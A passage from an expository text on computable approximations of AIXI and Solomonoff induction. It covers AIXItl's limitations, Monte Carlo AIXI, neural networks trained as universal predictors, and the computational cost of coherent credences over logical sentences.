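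Hutter illustrates what is lost under a time limit with a message encrypted using a public key that is the product of two large primes. AIXI needs very little data to learn to decrypt it, because a short program can factor the key, however slowly. AIXItl could also learn to decrypt it if its proof search ran long enough to find the factors, but that would take an impractical amount of time.

If all three limits grow, the highest claim after any given history approaches the best achievable value, because a candidate can approximate that value from below, stop after any number of steps and output the total so far as its claim. Hutter therefore expects AIXItl's behavior to converge to AIXI's "in some sense". Raising t alone would not be enough, since l and l_P would still restrict AIXItl to a finite list of programs.

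Hutter also believed that a program could approximate AIXI's exact choices in the limit, but Leike and Hutter later disproved this. AIXItl needs only nearly optimal choices, so ties between actions don't matter.

### A higher claim can earn less reward

The theorem about AIXItl covers only programs with short proofs of validity, and it compares their self-ratings rather than their rewards. This is much narrower than Hutter's description in his introduction, where he calls AIXItl superior to any other algorithm with the same limits on time and length.

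In the "safe" and "try" example, suppose every candidate that plays "safe" has time to run only the first environment program. The highest claim for "safe" is then 0.1. If another candidate runs the second environment program and plays "try", it can claim 0.125. AIXItl will choose "try", even though "safe" has the higher value and both claims are valid.

Hutter acknowledges that a program might find good actions quickly but need far too long to justify them. He doubts that complex programs can produce good actions without justifying them in some way, but that justification may not translate into an estimate of V. A program may also be a valid approximation even if its validity has no short proof, or no proof at all.

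Switching between programs causes another problem. Suppose that two cycles remain, only one environment fits the history, and its weight is 1 for simplicity. The list contains two programs:

| | First cycle | Second cycle | Total reward if followed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Plants, claims 1 | Harvests, claims 0 | 1 |
| Forager | Forages, claims 0.4 | Forages, claims 0.2 | 0.4 |

Planting earns nothing by itself, harvesting earns 1 after planting, and foraging earns 0.2 per cycle. The farmer program's second claim is far too low but still valid. AIXItl follows the farmer program in the first cycle and the forager program in the second, and earns a total of 0.2, less than either program would have earned on its own.

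A longer list might contain a program that claims 1 for harvesting, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Hutter makes a similar point about chess, where it is hard to take over another player's strategy mid-game. He expects less trouble in environments that divide into separate episodes, because AIXItl can switch programs between episodes.

In the first cycle, AIXItl's claim was 1, more than the reward it went on to receive. So AIXItl itself need not be a valid approximation, although every program on its list is one. Even where switching does no harm, proving AIXItl's claims valid would be difficult. The shortest argument would assume that everything the formal system proves is true, and by Löb's theorem a consistent system cannot prove that about itself.

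AIXItl also takes far more than t steps per cycle, so it is outside the class of programs that it beats. In the numerical example, it uses 10^39 steps to match the claims of programs that use a billion. A computer that fast could instead give all 10^39 steps to a single program, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXItl would do as well as that program.

The claims are about value under the universal mixture, so AIXItl inherits any fault in the prior, including the dependence on the universal machine that Leike and Hutter found in AIXI. Under the dogmatic prior in the lever example, pulling the right lever has an expected value of at most 0.048, so no valid program can claim more than that for it, however long the program runs. AIXItl therefore pulls left as soon as some program proves a higher claim for doing so.

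### When others can observe the computation

The definition of value assumes that an agent affects its environment only through its actions. But a physical computer also gives off heat, and others may be able to read the program in its memory. Critics argue that an AIXItl built inside the world could therefore lose to much simpler programs.

In one of their games, a robot can cooperate or exploit, and its opponent can cooperate or defect. The table lists the robot's payoff first.

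| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Robot exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The robot needs a long computation to work out how to exploit the opponent, and the computation warms its hardware. The opponent measures the robot's temperature and defects whenever it rises. A robot running a simple program that always cooperates stays cool and earns 2 per round. AIXItl runs its whole list of programs before every move, even when it cooperates, so the opponent always defects and AIXItl earns 1 per round.

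Over 1,000 rounds the simple program earns 2,000 and AIXItl earns 1,000, even if AIXItl has that same program on its list and follows its advice in every round. This is because the opponent reacts to the computation behind the move. AIXItl can learn to predict its reward of 1 per round perfectly, but none of its actions stops that computation.

In another game, the opponent offers cargo worth $100 in exchange for cargo worth $1. The opponent agrees only if it can read, in a fixed part of the robot's memory, a short program that commits the robot to the trade. A programmer can easily write a robot with such a program there, but AIXItl can't put one there itself because it controls only its output.

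Defenders reply that the fault lies in how the designer connected AIXItl to the robot. The designer could instead have the robot treat AIXItl's output as its new program. The robot would save a copy of AIXItl, run the program until it halts, and then restore the copy. This robot could show the opponent the required code. In the heat game, it could run a simple cooperative program for many rounds between restorations.

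This is a good reply to both games as described, but it doesn't solve the general problem. AIXItl has no control over the backup, so an opponent who objects to the backup can still defeat it. If the designer lets AIXItl overwrite itself without a backup, it may destroy itself while experimenting. The theorem also wouldn't apply to whatever program replaced it.

Defenders also object that the games are unfair, since any agent does badly in some environment, and people can't stop their brains from giving off heat either. Critics answer that the opponent would defect against any robot that heated up, not just AIXItl, and that many simple programs do well against it. They add that an ideal of rational action shouldn't have to share human limitations.

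Researchers also dispute whether AIXItl could learn that it is part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI's hypotheses leave out any world that contains another AIXI. AIXItl doesn't have this problem, because an otherwise computable world is still computable when it contains AIXItl agents, so it has a positive weight in the mixture. AIXItl might therefore learn to predict the behavior of a machine that is its own hardware. However, it would have to learn this before damaging the machine, and it would still need some action that protects the machine.

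*AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that learning about its hardware could make an approximate AIXI worse. If the agent came to explain everything through physics, including its own computer, it might doubt that its decisions have any effect and behave erratically. Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove failures of this kind, but they focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions together with its percepts, so their results don't settle what AIXItl would do.

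The heat game shows that AIXItl is not always the best program to install in a physical robot, even if we ignore the resources its computation uses. This doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, which compares claims about environments that respond only to actions.

### Regularities that nobody can prove

The proof requirement may also prevent AIXItl from learning an easy task. In a game described in *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, the agent sees a 512-bit string and then presses button 0 or button 1. Button 1 always pays a dollar, and button 0 pays nothing. Whichever button the agent presses, it then sees a 256-bit string whose hash is the string it saw first. (A hash is the output of a scrambling function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse.)

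After many rounds, the best explanation of the data is that every 512-bit string is a hash and that button 1 gives the reward. AIXI can use this explanation because its unlimited computation lets it check that the newest string is a hash. AIXItl's candidates can't find the 256-bit string in time, so they can't prove that this explanation fits the newest string. Their claims have to rely on environment programs that store the newest string directly as an exception.

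Past rounds give no evidence about which button pays in an exceptional round, because every earlier string turned out to be a hash. Some environment programs keep the old rule in exceptional rounds, and others reverse it. If the universal machine happens to make the reversing programs shorter, AIXItl may press button 0 forever. The same thing happens in every round, because no candidate can explain the newest string yet.

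A commenter objected that AIXItl should treat the hashes as random noise, because they have nothing to do with the reward. But an environment program that treated all the strings as noise would need about 512 extra bits for every round, so its weight would soon be negligible compared with that of a program that uses the hashes. The commenter is right that AIXItl may still do well, since continuing the old rule will often take a shorter program than reversing it. The argument is informal and shows only that AIXItl could fail with some universal machines.

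AIXItl runs into this difficulty because it counts only reward that its candidates can prove. A thousand confirmed hashes don't make it any more confident about the next one. A logical inductor assigns intermediate probabilities to unproved statements and revises them as it computes, so it can learn from such a pattern.

For this reason, some researchers see AIXItl as an attempt to make an uncomputable ideal computable, and logical induction as a solution to a new problem, what to believe about mathematical facts before there is time to settle them. This is a little unfair to AIXItl, because Hutter considered running all short programs an elementary idea and the rule for choosing between them his contribution. That rule does tell an agent how to act on unproved facts, but only by assuming the worst about them. Logical induction handles those facts better, but it produces beliefs rather than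 actions, so it doesn't replace AIXItl as a theory of how a bounded agent should act.

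## Approximations that run: Monte Carlo AIXI and trained networks

AIXItl is computable, but no physical computer could finish its proof search. An agent that chooses actions within seconds must consider far fewer hypotheses than AIXI does. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first practical agent based directly on AIXI's formula. They kept the formula's structure but replaced its two computationally demanding parts. Their agent uses a mixture of small trees instead of the mixture of all programs, and it samples random simulations instead of summing over all possible futures.

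### A mixture of suffix trees

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the last few bits. We start at the root, follow the branch for the most recent bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on until we reach a leaf. The leaf gives the probability that the next bit is a 1. Branches can differ in length, so a tree might use only the last bit if that bit is a 1, but the last three bits if it is a 0.

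Each leaf estimates its probability by counting. If a zeros and b ones have arrived at a leaf so far, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator gives a 1 the probability

$$\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}.$$

This starts at 1/2 and rises to 3/4 after a single 1.

The agent doesn't know which tree fits its environment, so it uses a mixture of all trees up to a maximum depth D. Context tree weighting, an algorithm that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, computes this mixture exactly.

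With D = 1 there are only two trees, each with a prior weight of 1/2. One uses no context, and the other uses the previous bit as context. Suppose the first bit is a 0, which serves only as context, and the next four bits are 1010. The tree without context gives these four bits a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128. In the other tree, the leaf for "previous bit 0" receives two ones and the leaf for "previous bit 1" receives two zeros. The KT estimator gives each pair a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so this tree gives the four bits a probability of (3/8)² = 9/64.

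| | Prior weight | Probability of 1010 | Weight afterwards | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that ignores the past | 1/2 | 3/128 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| Tree that looks at the last bit | 1/2 | 9/64 | 6/7 | 5/6 |
| Mixture | | 21/256 | | 11/14, or about 0.79 |

Deeper mixtures repeat this calculation at every node. Let KT_n be the KT probability of all the bits that arrived in context n, and let n0 and n1 be the two contexts that look one bit further back. Then

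$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1},$$

except at the maximum depth, where P_n is just KT_n. The value of P at the root is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. The product combines every possible subtree on one side with every possible subtree on the other in a single multiplication. For D = 10 there are about 10^181 trees, but each new bit changes the values at only 11 nodes.

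Each node above the maximum depth halves a tree's prior weight, so the mixture gives more weight to small trees, much as M does to short programs. Dominance also holds. On 1010 the mixture loses about 3.6 bits and the better tree about 2.8, and the difference is within the one bit allowed by that tree's prior weight of 1/2. Time-limited mixtures of programs have no such shortcut, because arbitrary programs don't split into independent parts that a single multiplication can combine.

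Veness and colleagues encode each action and percept as bits but use the action bits only as context, so the trees never predict the agent's actions. Each percept bit has its own mixture of trees, which lets the reward depend on different parts of the history than the observation does.

### Planning by simulation

In the largest test problem, a version of the video game Pac-Man, the agent has 4 actions and 2^16 possible observations. Planning four steps ahead as AIXI does would mean considering about 5 × 10^21 futures, even ignoring differences in reward. The agent instead ran 500 simulations before each move, and it used their results to build a search tree of possible histories:

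1. Starting from the current history, choose an action, draw a percept at random from the model's predictions, and repeat until the simulation leaves the part of the search tree built so far.
2. Add one new history to the search tree.
3. Continue with random actions up to the planning horizon.
4. Update the average reward of every history and action along the way.

In step 1, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

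$$\text{average reward}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}},$$

where rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of visits to this history, T_a is the number of times the search tried a there, and C sets the amount of exploration. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries and another 0.5 over 4 tries. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, their scores are about 0.82 and 1.58, so the search tries the second action again. As the tries accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the better action gets most of the simulations.

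During each simulation, the model also updates on the simulated percepts as if they were real, and the program undoes these updates afterward. A simulated agent can therefore gather information in one step and use it in the next, as in AIXI's formula.

A 2006 theorem by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári implies that, with a suitable C, the estimated values converge to the exact ones as the number of simulations grows, and the probability of choosing an inferior action goes to zero. Because the theorem concerns the limit, it gives little indication of how well the method works with 500 simulations.

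### Results on small problems

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems and compared it with two earlier learning agents on eight of them. U-Tree, from 1996, divides histories into states by testing whether they lead to different rewards. Active-LZ predicts with a scheme based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which many file compressors use. The new agent matched or beat both on all eight. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not handle tic-tac-toe, because it must list every possible percept in each cycle.

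The next table shows how much experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal play on an ordinary workstation of the time. The last column is for a version that replaces the search tree with a simpler planner, which tries each possible first action and then acts at random.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
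|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
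| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger problem, a tiger is hidden behind one of two doors. Listening loses the agent 1 point and identifies the tiger's door with 85% accuracy. Opening that door loses 100 points, and opening the other earns 10. In the extended version, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up to open a door, so it has to plan several steps in the right order. The extended version is the only problem where the search tree made a large difference. Veness and colleagues think that in the others, learning an accurate model matters more than planning.

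Kuhn poker uses a three-card deck, and the best possible average here is 1/18, or about 0.056, per round. The agent reached that average only after five million cycles.

In Pac-Man the agent could see only nearby walls and hints of food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its scores were still improving with more experience and more simulations.

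### What the proofs cover

The agent has strong prediction guarantees within the class of trees. A tree with ten leaves has 19 nodes, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−19), and the mixture loses at most 19 bits more than that tree does. If the true environment is a ten-leaf tree with fixed probabilities, the agent must also estimate those ten probabilities, which adds at most about 93 bits to the loss over a million bits of data. Unlike the regret bound for M, this part of the loss grows with the length of the data, but only logarithmically.

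Good predictions also give good estimates of value. Veness and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the average squared difference between its value under the mixture and its true value goes to zero, as long as the trees can represent the environment.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" gives a weaker argument for optimal action. It applies the self-optimising theorem to environments whose rules never change, where only the last n cycles matter and the agent can always recover from a mistake. The paper acknowledges that this argument isn't fully rigorous, because the theorem needs a class whose members can be listed, while the probabilities at the leaves of the agent's prediction trees range over a continuum. The argument also assumes that the agent plans to the end of its life, but the real agent planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead. Few experiments pay off that quickly, so its designers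 had to add random exploration. In tic-tac-toe, the agent was still choosing about 61% of its actions at random after 500,000 cycles. The agent therefore mostly loses AIXI's ability to work out when exploring is worthwhile.

The proofs cover only environments in the class, and some very simple environments fall outside it. One example is a sequence with a 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 everywhere else. A short program prints it, so M loses at most a few hundred bits. But the 96 bits before each 1 are soon all zeros, as they are before most of the 0s, so a tree of depth 96, the deepest that Veness and colleagues used, never learns the pattern. It loses more than 10,000 bits on the first million symbols. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

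More simulations bring this agent closer to the Bayes-optimal agent for its own mixture of trees. To bring it closer to AIXI, a designer has to add hypotheses. Adding them one at a time is easy, since a mixture of two mixtures is another mixture, and giving each half the weight adds at most one bit to the total log loss of either one alone. But the designer has to think of each hypothesis, such as one about the square numbers, before adding it.

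### Training a network to act as a mixture

Training a neural network is a way to get the predictions of a mixture without writing an algorithm for it. The designer repeatedly picks a source at random, with probability equal to its weight w, lets it generate a sequence, and adjusts the network to reduce its log loss on that sequence. If ξ is the mixture of the sources, the average loss of a predictor ρ is

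$$\text{average loss}=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho),$$

where H(ξ) is the average loss of ξ itself and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra loss of ρ. The extra loss is zero only if ρ makes the same predictions as ξ, so a perfectly trained network would be a Bayesian mixture.

Suppose that half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a trick coin that always lands heads. After three heads, the probability that the coin is the trick one is 8/9, so the mixture gives another head a probability of 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18. A network that minimises the loss must output the same probability. Its predictions adapt to the coin in use even though its weights stay fixed after training.

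Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used random programs as the sources. Their programming language has seven instructions, and they ran each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, keeping at most 256 symbols of output. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so they drew programs from a distribution that produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They also proved that, without these limits on steps, memory and output, changing the distribution leaves the mixture universal under mild conditions, mainly that every finite program keeps a positive probability.

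With the limits, even perfect training would produce only a time-limited mixture. But the network doesn't have to run all those programs each time it predicts, because much of that computation happened during training. Researchers call this amortisation.

The exact mixture for random programs is impractical to calculate, so Grau-Moya and colleagues first tested their method on sequences from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is optimal. On sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type that reads one symbol at a time into a running memory) essentially matched context tree weighting. Context tree weighting works equally well at any length, but on 1,024 symbols the Transformers failed and the LSTMs got only moderately worse.

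Larger networks predicted the output of random programs better, and all the networks did worse on longer programs. Every network's loss was below a loose upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. Transformers trained on this data also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that universal data is useful for training, but say they cannot guarantee that the networks are universal. Their convergence result assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it, and they call both assumptions unrealistic.

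### Good on average, bad on rare programs

A real network always has some extra loss. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds when that extra loss is at most η bits. The amount depends on whether we average over environments or consider a single environment with weight w.

| | Exact mixture | Predictor with extra loss η |
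|---|---|---|
| Total squared error in one environment | Of order log(1/w) | Up to order log(1/w) + η/w |
| Average excess over the exact mixture, weighted by w | 0 | At most 0.69η |
| Average excess after a switch to another universal machine, with programs up to c bits longer or shorter | Of order c | At most of order c + 4^c·η |

Li and Teng prove that the term η/w is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose a program of weight 2^(−20) prints a fixed sequence, and no other hypothesis fits once its opening symbols have appeared. An approximation could match the exact mixture except after that opening, where it gives each of the next 10,485 symbols a probability of 1/2. The opening appears in about one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture, so the change adds less than 0.01 bits to the average loss. On this program's output, the change adds 10,485 bits, while the exact mixture loses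 at most 20 bits in total.

The last row of the table shows that the choice of universal machine matters much more for an approximation than for the exact mixture. With c = 20, switching machines adds at most about 20 bits to the exact mixture's loss, but it multiplies η in the approximation's bound by 4^20, or about a trillion. Defenders of M who say that the choice of machine adds only a constant to the loss can't rely on the same constant for a trained network.

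Li and Teng's bound on the total error is finite in every computable environment if η is finite. But by Putnam's argument, any computable predictor makes errors forever on some computable sequence. So no real network can have a finite η relative to the universal mixture over an unlimited future. The bounds can apply to a network only up to a fixed sequence length, or relative to a smaller mixture.

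The theorem also has a more encouraging implication for designers. If an important but rare family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the approximation term for that family is on average of order η/λ, however rare the family was before. When λ and η are both 0.01, the term is of order 1. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add targeted examples to training data and to combine the output of random programs with real-world data.

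### Evidence from language models

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues extend the argument to large language models in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026). Those models are trained on text, code and mathematics, which come from many kinds of processes, rather than on random programs. In their view, training on this mixture approximates training on a biased version of universal data.

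They support this with compression results. A predictor can compress a file to about as many bits as its total log loss on that file, so better prediction means a smaller file. Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text, compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the PNG image format. It compressed speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the FLAC audio format. A model that had learned only facts about language could not compress images and speech this well.

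These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the test files contained one gigabyte. Solomonoff's prior gives longer hypotheses less weight, and if model size is counted in the same spirit, the large models do worse than ordinary compressors. Networks of up to 20 million parameters can beat ordinary compressors even with their own size included, but only on the kinds of data they were trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data appears somewhere between 20 million and a billion parameters, and Genewein and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

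Other evidence counts against the Bayesian reading. A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.7 must expect her probability after the next toss to average 0.7, since otherwise she should already have a different one. Falck and colleagues tested leading language models for this property on data whose order doesn't matter, and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behavior only from a perfectly trained network. They are right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on imperfect training.

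Training can fail to find a good solution even when the objective favors it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed training objectives for Transformers that penalize the network's complexity as well as its errors. They proved that the network with the best score compresses any data optimally, up to an additive constant, as the limits on its resources grow. On an algorithmic task, one such objective favored a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find it from random starting settings. Ordinary training takes much less computation than Levin search but has no comparable guarantee of success.

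*Proof idea*, an informal post, makes another attempt to derive the link to Solomonoff induction from the structure of networks. It suggests that exact Bayesian learning over a network's parameters amounts to Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, time and memory. Simple programs would get more weight because many more parameter settings implement them, and ordinary training would approximate the exact learning with less computation.

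A commenter objected that the regret bound holds for any list of hypotheses with any positive weights, so applying it to networks doesn't show a connection with program length. If the parameters vary continuously, the loss also contains a term that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, as it does for the leaves of a suffix tree. With enough data, that term outweighs the prior. The objection is a sound criticism of the outline, because the claim about how many parameter settings implement each program needs a separate proof.

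### Do trained systems approach the ideal?

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that something like Solomonoff induction must be part of any explanation of why general-purpose AI works. To extend their point about data and bias to evolution, they imagine creatures each born with a random function on the numbers 0 to 18. A creature survives a day only if its function gives the right answer to that day's question. If all functions are equally common at the start, creatures that survive three days pass a new test on the fourth with probability 1/19, which is no better than chance. Evolution and past experience therefore can't produce a useful bias unless one existed from the start. They know of only one general answer, their preference for accessible programs, and they see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

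AIXI Labs, a research organisation where Ebtekar works, extends the idea to agents. In its 2026 announcement, it says it believes that agents trained by reinforcement over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It adds that this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and that nobody yet knows how limits on computation and model size affect the bias towards simplicity. One of its researchers makes the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to express the problems of controlling a superintelligent agent. This could be true even if no trained system ever converges to AIXI.

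Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal is useful to people who build learning systems, and his argument about the choice of machine implies that the success of an "approximation" tells us little about M. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites his earlier conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of M's optimality properties. Putnam's argument supports this conclusion for guarantees that cover every computable sequence. Li and Teng's average guarantee still holds under approximation, but it is relative to the weights in the training data, which a designer chose.

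A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement finds it plausible that a theorist can define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that agents converge to AIXI under the training methods companies actually use. AIXI treats reward as the goal, whereas developers use reward as a signal of the behavior they want. Developers have settled on training with text followed by reinforcement in short episodes because the signal works fairly well there, and the commenter expects them to move to longer tasks only if it keeps working. In the same discussion, a member of AIXI Labs calls large language models the best known approximation of AIXI.

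Predicting well also doesn't guarantee acting well, so even a perfect approximation of Solomonoff induction would not automatically approximate AIXI. Suppose a network learns to imitate doctors who give a drug only after a positive test, but the records leave out the test results. When the network itself prescribes the drug, it may treat the prescription as evidence that the patient tested positive. Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions and consider them a major obstacle to turning predictors into agents. The agent that Veness and colleagues built avoids this particular mistake because its model never treats the agent's actions as data to explain.

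Ebtekar and colleagues make a good case that successful learners need a bias that suits the world, and that a preference for accessible programs is a strong candidate. But a network can share this preference without inheriting any guarantee. The experiments have mostly found that larger networks do better, that longer programs are harder to learn, and that average scores are high. We would expect these results whether or not the networks inherit a guarantee.

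Average scores are especially weak evidence. Grau-Moya and colleagues evaluated their networks on 6,000 sequences at a time. A program with probability 2^(−20) has about a 0.6% chance of appearing in such a sample, so the failure in Li and Teng's example would almost certainly go unnoticed. Training can also miss rare programs, since most programs with probability 2^(−30) would not appear even once in the 64 million sequences the networks trained on.

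A better test would choose programs deliberately and measure the worst regret at each weight. If the mixture's guarantee also holds for a network, the network's regret on a program of weight w should stay below about log(1/w) bits and stop growing as the sequence gets longer. The test should also include programs of equal length that take very different numbers of steps, because a time-limited mixture gives them equal weight if they finish within the limit, while a network with a fixed number of layers may predict only the fast ones well. Experimenters could also remove a family of programs from the training data. If the network still predicts that family well, the biases of its architecture and training method are responsible, since the mixture theorem gives no guarantee for a source with zero weight.

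Tests of this kind can refute a guarantee but cannot establish one for every program in a class. Willems and colleagues proved such a guarantee for context tree weighting from the algorithm itself. For a trained network, a guarantee would require proving a bound on η from the finished network or its training. Genewein and colleagues list practical bounds of this kind among the field's open problems.

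## Logical omniscience and the cost of coherent belief

Unlike the predictors and agents so far, which assign probabilities to data, the logically omniscient Bayesian assigns them to sentences. Requiring these probabilities to be coherent implicitly demands unlimited computation, because every theorem of a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, must get credence 1. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the 10^100th digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not anyone has calculated it. A mathematician who sensibly gives each possible digit a credence of 1/10 is incoherent.

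### No program can compute coherent credences

Two sets are *computably inseparable* if no program that always halts outputs yes for every member of one set and no for every member of the other. The sentences provable in arithmetic and the sentences refutable in arithmetic are computably inseparable, and coherent credences would separate them.

To prove this, suppose that a program computes credences c that give 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. For any program e, let S_e be the sentence "program e, run on its own text, stops and prints 0". If e does stop on its own text, arithmetic can prove what it prints by following the run step by step. S_e is then a theorem if e prints 0, and refutable if e prints anything else. Now write a contrary program D:

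1. Given the text of a program e, calculate c(S_e) to within 1/4.
2. If the result is at least 1/2, print 1. Otherwise print 0.

D always stops, because c is assumed to be computable. If D prints 0 when run on its own text, then S_D is a theorem and c(S_D) = 1, so step 1 gives at least 3/4 and D prints 1. If it prints 1, then S_D is refutable and c(S_D) = 0, so step 1 gives at most 1/4 and D prints 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no program computes c.

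Giving up additivity would not help, because the proof does not require adding credences. Approximating credences from below, as with Solomonoff's M, would not help either. A coherent credence in A is 1 minus the credence in "not A", so a program that approached every credence from below would also approach every credence from above, which would make c computable.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. If a program could compute coherent credences, it could go through all sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping its credence in the conjunction of the accepted sentences above zero. The accepted sentences would form a consistent, computable theory that contains arithmetic and decides every sentence, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. They also construct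 coherent credences that are limit-computable, but consider them useless for finite beings. Statisticians rely on limits too, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates converge.

Coherence is computationally demanding even without arithmetic. A reasoner might assign credences to a finite list of sentences built from yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not". These credences are coherent if some weighting of the possible combinations of facts reproduces them, and 100 facts have about 10^30 combinations. Someone who has a suitable weighting can quickly show that the credences are coherent, because a weighting for k credences never needs more than k + 1 combinations. Finding a weighting is hard, because even a single credence of 1 in a complicated formula is coherent only if some combination makes the formula true. Deciding whether one does is the standard NP-complete problem,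 as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits the proof that checking coherence is NP-complete to Georgakopoulos and colleagues in 1988 and Itamar Pitowsky in 1991.

### Confidence in universal laws

Coherence leaves open what to believe about sentences that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, and filling this gap by raising confidence in a law as more cases are verified makes the problem worse. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, recalls Kurt Gödel's example of the law that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not 0. Gödel thought that the probability of this law converges to 1 as someone verifies it for larger n. The logician George Boolos asked at which n it would exceed 0.999.

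Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can follow Gödel's suggestion for all such laws without misjudging other true sentences. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), which released the result, if a reasoner meets some plausible coherence conditions and becomes certain in the limit of every true law whose individual cases can be checked, its credences become arbitrarily low for some short, true sentences of the form "for every n there is an m such that…".

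A self-referential sentence shows why. Let G be the sentence "after every stage n, there is a later stage at which the program's credence in G is below 1%". Suppose G is false. Then from some stage N onwards, the credence stays at 1% or more. This law is true, and anyone can check each case by running the program, so the program's credence in the law rises towards 1. But the law contradicts G, so the credence in G must fall towards 0 and drop below 1% after stage N, which contradicts the law. G is therefore true, and the program's credence in it is below 1% at infinitely many stages.

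This rules out any computable approximation to the credences that Hutter and colleagues proposed, under which instances can confirm a law. Their proposal requires the credence in "every number has this property" to equal the limit of the credences in "the first n numbers all have it" as n grows. If a law is true and its cases can be checked, each case is provable, so the law gets credence 1. G also gets credence 1, because each of its cases can be proved by pointing to the right stage. A program whose guesses converged to these credences would therefore have to be both certain of G and in doubt about it.

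Mercier and colleagues show that applying this condition repeatedly gives credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so even a machine with a device that solves the halting problem cannot compute these credences.

### A bookmaker who knows more logic

The best-known argument for coherence treats credences as betting prices. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay $1.20 for two bets that together return $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's prices should never allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

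Someone with credence 0.1 in the true value of a digit of π will sell, for 10 cents, a bet that is certain to pay $1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) cites Ellery Eells for the point that the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. This loss is less damning than one caused by inconsistent prices, which the reasoner could have noticed by comparing two of them. It is much like losing a bet on a coin that the bookmaker has already seen. The Dutch book argument is therefore most convincing for logical connections that the reasoner can recognise.

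I. J. Good in 1950 and the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967 proposed weakening coherence along these lines. In Hacking's version, the credence in A may exceed the credence in B until the reasoner has established that A implies B. The Dutch book argument then still applies to books that the reasoner can notice. The main objection, which Garrabrant and colleagues press, is that this weaker standard gives no guidance about what to believe before the reasoner has a proof. An unfounded credence of 0.99 that the digit is a 7 is as acceptable as 0.1.

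Also in 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage described the difficulty without claiming to solve it. A person who must bet on a remote digit of π has to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox, but could not prove it. Leaving the theory unchanged keeps the Dutch book argument intact, but also keeps the unreasonable requirement to compute the digit whatever the expense.

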